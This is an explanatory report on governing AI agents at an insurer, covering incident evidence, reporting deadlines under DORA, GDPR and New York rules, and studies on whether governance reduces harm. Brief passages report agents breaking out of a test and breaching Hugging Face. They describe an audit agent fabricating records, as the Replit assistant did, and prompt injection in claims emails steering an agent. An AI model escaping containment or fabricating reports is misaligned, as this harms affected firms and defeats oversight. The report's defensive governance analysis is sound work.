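**Evidence.** According to Hoefer, the practices call for preserving evidence, reconstructing the agent's actions, keeping tamper-resistant logs, analyzing the root cause and reporting afterwards. All of this applies to a deployer such as the insurer, which may not hold all the evidence. It can record what it sent to the model and what came back, but only the vendor can say whether the model changed on the night of the incident. The incident plan should therefore include the vendor's emergency contact and a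 prepared request for records.

A candid report can also help someone suing the company, as Hoefer notes, because it may show what engineers knew and when. Some companies will be tempted to write as little as possible. The insurer could keep a plain record of times, actions and test results, and have its lawyers give their advice in a separate document. It would still have to disclose some uncomfortable facts, but an investigation that avoids them is unlikely to prevent another incident.

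**Notification.** Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to an authority from the ongoing exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. The insurer needs both. It sends formal reports to its regulators, but other companies may be using the same lookup tool, and a short warning on Saturday could help them avoid the same fault.

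Some of the practices don't apply to an insurer that uses a model over the internet. It can't copy the model's internal data, so it has little use for the advice on preventing unauthorised copies. The advice on single-use test infrastructure matters more to companies that run many experiments. NIST lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, so for now the insurer will have to settle its share by contract.

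### People outside the organisation

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is a little harsh, since practice 8 covers affected parties and recommends a channel for receiving their reports. But the guidance is voluntary and addressed to organisations that run agents, so it gives an outsider such as the Philadelphia police no right to be told about an incident by a certain date, to see the logs or to receive compensation.

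The insurer could be such an outsider. If an AI company's test agent filed false claims on the insurer's website, the insurer would have to use its own records to work out what had happened. SANS asks whether a firm's plan covers a vendor's test that breaches the firm's systems, including whom to call, what to request and what the firm would owe its customers. The insurer should request the time of every action, the accounts involved, a copy of any data taken, and written confirmation that the AI company has deleted that data.

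The insurer should also do more for the 67 affected customers than the law requires. They need to know which details were sent out, to whom, and what to watch for. A monitored address on the insurer's website would let people without a policy number, such as a garage or another driver, report odd behaviour by the agent. Such reports could also shorten the next incident, since a customer's complaint uncovered the lookup fault.

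### The insurer's reporting deadlines

At 08:00 on Saturday, the insurer classes the lookup fault as major under DORA. The fault affects a critical service, it has compromised customers' data, and the claims service has been down for more than two hours. The insurer is six hours ahead of New York. If it uses all the time available and files each DORA report at its deadline, the timetable is:

| Report | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Deadline |
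|---|---|---|---|
| DORA: initial notification | Classification as major, 08:00 Saturday | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after noticing | 12:00 Saturday, April 10 |
| DORA: intermediate report | Sending the initial notification | 72 hours | 12:00 Tuesday, April 13 |
| DORA: final report | Sending the latest intermediate report | One month | Thursday, May 13 |
| GDPR: data protection authority | Becoming aware of the breach, 02:00 Saturday | 72 hours where feasible | 02:00 Tuesday, April 13 |
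| New York's Part 500, if it applies | Determining that a cybersecurity incident occurred, here 08:00 Saturday | 72 hours | 08:00 Tuesday, April 13 (02:00 in New York) |

**DORA.** Delegated Regulation 2025/301 sets these time limits. The 24-hour limit matters when classification is slow. If the insurer had classed the fault as major at 23:00 on Saturday, its notification would have been due three hours later, at 02:00 on Sunday. Whoever classifies an incident should therefore call the compliance officer first.

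When a DORA deadline falls on a weekend or public holiday, many firms can file by noon on the next working day. The exception doesn't cover initial and intermediate reports from banks and certain other important firms. If the insurer qualified and waited until noon on Monday, its intermediate report would be due at noon on Thursday. Planning for Saturday would still be sensible, because the same fault on a Tuesday would leave only four hours. DORA also requires the insurer to tell clients without undue delay if a major incident affects their financial interests.

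**GDPR.** European data protection authorities consider a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that personal data has been compromised. The complaint at 02:00 included another customer's details, so the insurer can't safely count the deadline from 08:00. Under an EU regulation on time limits, periods of two days or more must include at least two working days, which might extend the deadline. The insurer shouldn't need to rely on that argument, since it can send what it knows on Monday and add details later.

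The insurer must notify the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and sending bank details to strangers would be hard to fit within that exception. If the risk to customers is high, the insurer must also tell them without undue delay.

**New York.** Whether there was an attacker matters most here, because Part 500 defines a cybersecurity event as an act or attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system, disrupt it or misuse it. An honest mistake by a supplier may not count. If an attacker did tamper with the tool, the event is reportable when it affects the insurer and requires notice to any government body, and the European reports could meet the notice condition. On Saturday morning the insurer can't yet rule out an attack, so the cautious course is to count the deadline from 08:00 and file on Monday if the cause is still unclear.

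The insurer should use one factual timeline for its reports to all three authorities. Otherwise, a hurried compliance officer could give the data protection authority one start time for the incident and the financial regulator another. The underwriter may also require prompt notice.

### Reforms to the reporting rules

The AI omnibus that took effect in July 2026 didn't change these deadlines. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate omnibus on data and cybersecurity that would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only when the risk to people is high. Companies would send their GDPR, DORA and NIS2 reports through a single entry point, but DORA's time limits would stay the same.

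The timetable gives the deadlines without the proposed amendments. The insurer should check whether the proposal has become law before finalising its plan, but a report within 72 hours would also meet the proposed 96-hour limit. For the lookup fault, the longer limit would move the GDPR deadline from Tuesday to 02:00 on Wednesday.

The United States is preparing another rule, which would require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that the final rule was expected that month, but it was still pending on September 28, with key details uncertain (Poireault (2026), in *US*). The insurer should check whether the final version covers its New York business.

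### What frontier developers must report

The companies that make the most capable models have different deadlines:

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, for signatories with the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
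| White House demand of October 2026 | Immediately |

Hoefer reports that, a few days after making its demand, the White House assigned an official to design a reporting process. An immediate deadline is hard to apply until companies know what counts as an incident and whom to tell.

The thresholds differ even more than the deadlines. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules didn't require an independent investigation. The insurer, by contrast, has to report 67 misdirected emails within three days. Each threshold fits its law's purpose, which is catastrophes for SB 53 and personal data for the GDPR, but together they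 leave out serious incidents that neither kill anyone nor expose personal data.

Reporting an incident also doesn't guarantee that anyone can investigate it. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. The October practices recommend keeping such evidence but don't require it.

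*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for extending independent reporting to open models and agents, which people can run without a frontier developer's involvement. This would produce a fuller record of what goes wrong, though a small company might struggle with the extra paperwork. A short voluntary report of near-misses could be a reasonable start.

Nearly all these reporting deadlines run from when a company discovers or classifies an incident, not from when the incident happens. Under a 15-day rule that runs from discovery, the two months before Anthropic noticed the false tip wouldn't have counted. The insurer should therefore set its own time limit for detecting incidents, such as 24 hours for a misdirected email, and plant test cases to measure how often it meets that limit.

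## Testing whether governance reduces harm

The insurer now has a register, a named owner, payment limits, tested controls and an incident plan. These cost money, and the finance director could reasonably ask whether they reduce the harm done by the claims agent. To answer, the insurer would need to know how faults, attacks and losses have changed and how they would have changed without these measures, because proof that the measures exist doesn't show their effect.

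### Measures of activity and measures of effect

Activity measures count completed work, such as policies signed, staff trained and reviews finished on time, while effect measures track the results that work is meant to improve, such as how quickly staff stop a faulty agent or how much money the insurer loses. In the earlier example, every activity measure could have been at 100% while the agent paid claims without supervision after the update merged the two payment commands.

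Measures of activity are quick and easy to collect. If only 40% of clerks had attended the training, there would be little point in looking for its effects yet. But a manager can raise these numbers without making anybody safer. Cloud Security Alliance's *From Security to Proof of AI Trust* warns that governance becomes "shelfware" if it doesn't change the numbers that finance chiefs and regulators care about. Its examples include incidents that last hours instead of days and mistakes that do less damage.

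The insurer could start with five measures. The sample values cover one month, except those for the drills and staged attacks, which cover a quarter.

| Measure | Formula | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Agents with a confirmed owner ÷ all agents that a fresh search finds | 27 ÷ 36 = 75% |
| Time to stop | Time of the last wrong payment − time the fault began, in unannounced drills | Median 42 minutes; worst 95 minutes |
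| Attacks blocked | Staged attacks that would have caused no harm ÷ staged attacks | 194 ÷ 200 = 97% |
| Control coverage | Automatic payments with a matching log entry ÷ automatic payments on the bank statement | 10,194 ÷ 10,200 = 99.94% |
| Loss per claim | (Wrong payments + incident costs − money recovered) ÷ claims handled | (€21,000 + €6,000 − €3,000) ÷ 12,000 = €2.00 |

The share of agents with a named owner only partly measures whether governance reduces harm, since naming an owner doesn't stop a theft. The share also depends heavily on which agents the insurer counts. The register lists 28 agents, of which 27 have an owner, so dividing by the register would give 96%. That figure would leave out the eight unregistered agents that the fresh search found.

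**Time to stop** is measured in drills on a copy of the agent that can't pay anyone. The worst result matters more than the median. If the slowest drill took 95 minutes, a fault lasting that long would cost about €38,800 at €1,470 a payment and the usual rate of claims, more than the €25,000 the board is willing to lose. The insurer would have to find out why the drill took so long, or lower the payment limit.

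The share of attacks blocked would reach 100% if the payment service held every payment, so the insurer should report it alongside the share of genuine payments wrongly held. Each quarter, testers could repeat half of the attacks to allow a fair comparison and replace the other half so that engineers can't prepare only for old ones.

**Control coverage** looks excellent in the table, but six payments bypassed the rules, and someone needs to explain each of them.

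**Loss per claim** is the measure closest to what the finance director wants to know, but it is the hardest to interpret. Staff know only about the errors they have found, so the figure for wrong payments should come from checking a random sample. If monitoring improves, recorded losses may rise at first. Large losses are also rare. If governance halved the yearly chance of a major loss from 20% to 10%, the chance of a year without one would rise only from 80% to 90%, so one such year is weak evidence that governance works. The other four measures will respond sooner. The insurer should record all five before it introduces a new control, so that it has a baseline.

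### IBM's study of breached organisations

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026), which sponsored and analysed the study, put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million.

ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), which Emerging Europe republished, reports that 21% of 602 organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application. Of the organisations that had an incident, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, such as permissions based on a person's role. Of all 602, 40% applied access controls to their AI models and data, 32% had a finished AI policy, and 33% were still writing one.

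In the study, identity and access management, which covers who can log in and what they can reach, was associated with a breach cost $225,622 below average, while failure to comply with regulations was associated with one $201,112 above average. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million.

About 126 of the organisations had an AI incident, and 116 of those lacked proper access controls. If 241 organisations had such controls and 361 didn't, the incident rate was 4% with controls and 32% without, so controls would seem to prevent about seven in eight incidents.

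That conclusion would be unreliable because "proper" access controls may be a stricter standard than any access controls at all, so the two figures may not be comparable. The organisations also reported on themselves, and the researchers chose a sample that they believed leaned towards firms with mature security. IBM sells identity products and advertises them for AI agents on the web page for its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026).

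### Why breached firms cannot show cause

Even if every firm answered accurately, a study that includes only breached firms would have trouble showing what prevents breaches. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI and 920 of them lack access controls. If the controls do nothing and 10% of each group has an AI incident, there will be 100 incidents, 92 of them at firms without controls. A researcher who studied only those 100 firms would find that 92% lacked controls, even though the controls made no difference. To learn whether the controls helped, the researcher would also need to count the firms that had no incident.

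Average costs can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that without governance, a group of firms would have nine breaches costing €100,000 each and one costing €1 million, and that governance prevents eight of the small ones. Total losses fall from €1.9 million to €1.1 million, but the average cost of a breach rises from €190,000 to €550,000, so governance would look harmful in a study of cost per breach.

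Firms that govern AI well probably do other things well too. In IBM's data, organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work had an average breach cost of $4 million, against $5.93 million for those that used none. ComplexDiscovery points out that the study doesn't control for the maturity of their security programmes, so better-run firms may have both bought more tools and contained breaches faster. Hindsight is another problem, because a firm that has just had an AI incident has already looked for the control it lacked.

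Changes from year to year are no more reliable. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), 97% of AI-related breaches were at organisations without proper access controls. The later fall to 92% doesn't show an improvement, because each year's study draws a different sample. The 2025 report also stated that a lack of governance was "driving up breach costs", a stronger claim than this kind of study can support.

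### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Ordinary cybersecurity has a longer record, though it is only an analogy. The UK has run a certification scheme called Cyber Essentials since 2014, based on five technical controls against common internet attacks. An organisation earns the basic certificate by assessing itself and having an outsider verify its answers. Cyber Essentials Plus also requires an independent tester to examine its systems.

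Smaller organisations certified under Cyber Essentials can get free cyber insurance, which produces claims data. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, by Anne W, gives a later figure of 92%, from the provider of the free insurance. Claims data are better evidence than a study of breached firms because they include organisations that never had a breach.

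Organisations choose whether to apply for Cyber Essentials, so the 92% figure does not prove that the scheme improves security, although a minister cited it as proof in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, out of more than 5 million eligible. Such a small minority is likely to be unusually careful. Pye Tait Consulting also suggests that certified organisations may be predisposed to good security.

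Existing differences between the organisations could explain the whole gap only if those that applied were already about 12 times less likely to claim than the others, which seems a lot. The controls could also plausibly prevent incidents, since Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 evaluation in which they dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined. The scheme therefore probably reduces claims, but by an unknown amount smaller than 92%.

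The minister also stated that organisations that require their suppliers to hold the certificate have fewer incidents through those suppliers. Pye Tait Consulting's survey gives this claim little support. Of 315 users, 8% had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risk, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say, so most evidently had no way to measure the effect.

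Cyber Essentials is useful to the insurer mainly because it is narrow. The assessor checks for five particular controls rather than a general commitment to security. The results are little evidence about a certificate that covers only policies and meetings, and the five controls weren't designed to stop an email from misleading an AI agent.

### Hospitals that adopted security in name

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, looked at whether security tools help organisations that adopt them mainly for show. They followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and matched them to 938 breaches. At each hospital, they counted up to ten kinds of security tool, such as encryption and intrusion detection.

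Hospitals with more security tools had more breaches. The result barely changed when the researchers compared the tools in one year with breaches in other years, so it probably isn't explained by hospitals buying tools after a breach. The researchers suggest that advertising new security may attract hackers.

The researchers then used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. They called one group "symbolic" adopters, which have the tools but don't build them into daily work, and the other "substantive" adopters. Having more tools was associated with a breach risk that grew over the years among symbolic adopters, but with no significant growth among substantive adopters, for whom the benefit took at least a year to appear. University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018) compares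 symbolic adopters to a homeowner who buys an alarm and puts up the sign but never turns the alarm on.

Nobody visited the hospitals to check whether staff had turned on the security technology. The model sorted hospitals into two groups by their breaches, and the researchers labelled one group symbolic adopters because its other traits fitted their theory. Those hospitals tended, for example, to be smaller, older and run for profit. Concluding that symbolic adoption led to more breaches is therefore partly circular. The model also estimates a gap of 38 percentage points in breach risk between the groups in 2013, when only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach, so either the symbolic group was tiny or the model overstated its risk.

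In a smaller study, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, Kwon and Johnson (2013) used data from 243 hospitals to test whether compliance itself helps. Compliance significantly improved actual security at hospitals whose security operations were immature, but had no effect where those operations were mature. In related work, Kwon and Johnson found that breach-prevention and auditing policies had more effect together than either had alone.

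### The paperwork objection

Critics of governance can cite much of this evidence. Security budgets are limited, so money spent on compliance can't also pay for engineering. If the insurer has €60,000 left this year, it could pay consultants to prepare for a certificate, or an engineer to make the software open only the policy record for the current claim. The engineering work would probably protect customers better, but managers who are judged on audits will tend to choose the certificate because it is easier to show to a regulator. The problem gets worse if staff then learn to produce whatever the auditor asks for.

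Even experts can fail to carry out their own controls. In Control D's *Why Your Audit Passed But Security Failed*, John Verry, who has led audits against the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 since 2006, says that six months into his own firm's attempt at certification, it had never done its user account reviews or updated a supplier's risk review. The same may happen with the governance of AI agents. According to the subtitle of an article by Wilson (2026), in *A live operational risk*, AI governance "exists on paper" but enforcement doesn't.

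Engineering controls also lose their value if nobody maintains them. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an update quietly disables the payment rule. Without checks, the rule has a 54% chance of still working after a year. If someone tests it every month and repairs any fault at once, it will be out of action about 2.5% of the time. Governance here means giving someone the job of running the test and the authority to get faults fixed. The test might take half a day a month, so this costs far less than €60,000.

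Research on ordinary security partly supports the reply. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies of which security measures work. The two most effective were managing the "attack surface" (the systems an attacker can reach) and installing fixes promptly. Both are technical tasks, but they depend on an up-to-date list of systems and on somebody doing the work every week. The hospital study is also evidence against the idea that buying more security tools is enough.

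Verry's experience shows a limit to the reply, because his firm's checks lapsed as easily as a technical control might. The insurer can reduce this risk by scheduling the monthly test in software and alerting the security chief if no result arrives.

The objection is strongest against work that doesn't change any control. Before approving a governance task, the insurer could ask which of the five measures it should improve, and drop the task if none has improved after a year. It would still have to meet its legal requirements, but could do so as cheaply as possible. Kwon and Johnson's results suggest that the balance also depends on the firm. An insurer at OWASP's governance Level 1 would probably gain more from a compliance deadline than a firm whose engineers already test their controls every week.

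### When agents produce the audit evidence

Collecting compliance evidence is tedious, so firms have a good reason to give the job to an agent. Kashyap (2026) asks, *If an AI agent is attesting your controls, who's attesting the agent?* *The Unattested Agent* explains that older security systems implicitly assume that whoever is being supervised doesn't also supply the evidence. For example, a badge reader, not the employee, records when the employee enters the building. An agent that both acts and reports on its actions breaks this assumption.

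Suppose the insurer's compliance officer asks a second agent to assemble 12 months of access reviews, but the August review never took place. The agent might report the gap, or it might make up a plausible summary, much as the Replit assistant invented records. If it made up the summary, the auditor would receive all 12 documents and every measure of activity would look perfect. Some measures of effect could also be wrong if the same agent calculated them.

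Using a separate agent helps less than it seems to, because both agents may make the same mistakes if they run on the same model. A prompt injection in the claims emails could also manipulate the evidence agent if it read them. The insurer's payment log leaves out the emails' text, so the log can't pass such an injection to the agent.

The risk of using an agent to prepare audit evidence depends on the task. Copying a bank statement into a folder is fairly safe, because the auditor can get the original from the bank. Summarising 10,000 log entries is riskier, and a named person, not the agent, should judge whether a control worked all year. The insurer should give the evidence agent read-only access, label everything it writes and keep the original records for the auditor.

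It can also test the evidence agent as it tests the clerks, by removing a few records from a test copy and counting how many of the gaps the agent reports. For real audits, a person could recheck a random sample of about 60 documents, which would very probably include at least one error if the error rate were 5%.

### A study that could settle the matter

To find out whether governance reduces harm, researchers would have to decide at random which firms receive it. They might recruit 600 medium-sized firms that already use agents and have basic technical controls. Every firm would keep meeting its legal duties, so the trial would test only what firms do beyond the minimum. The researchers would divide the firms into three equal groups:

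| Group | What each firm receives for a year |
|---|---|
| Comparison | Nothing new until the trial ends |
| Engineering | €50,000 for better technical controls |
| Governance | €50,000 for named owners, an accurate register, monthly control tests and incident drills |

Spending the same amount on both treatments would test the paperwork objection directly. If the engineering group did better, that would support the critics' view that additional money should go to engineering. A better result for the governance group would count against the usual advice to build first and organise later.

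Outside testers would stage attacks and faults without knowing which group each firm was in. They would measure how long each firm took to stop its agent and whether the attack would have caused harm. If attacks succeeded at 20% of firms in one group and 10% in the other, a trial with 200 firms in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Real losses would be harder to study. If 5% of firms had a major loss each year and governance halved that, the researchers would need about 900 firms in each of three groups, or 2,700 in total. A trial that large is possible, given how many organisations hold a Cyber Essentials certificate. An underwriter could run it among its customers and measure losses by their claims. The researchers should publish their plan in advance and publish the results whatever they are. The funder should sell neither governance nor engineering tools.

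The trial would have weaknesses. Firms that volunteer may be more careful than others. A year may also be too short, given the delay that Angst and colleagues found. Agents would change during the trial, so the results would apply more reliably to practices such as monthly testing than to any particular product.

The insurer can use part of the design now. It has about a dozen agents in regular use and can't improve its oversight of them all at once, so it could choose the order at random. Each month, it would compare drill results for the agents that already have the new arrangements with results for those still waiting. A dozen agents are too few to show an effect on losses, but a drop in the time it takes to stop an agent from 90 minutes to 30 would be easy to see.
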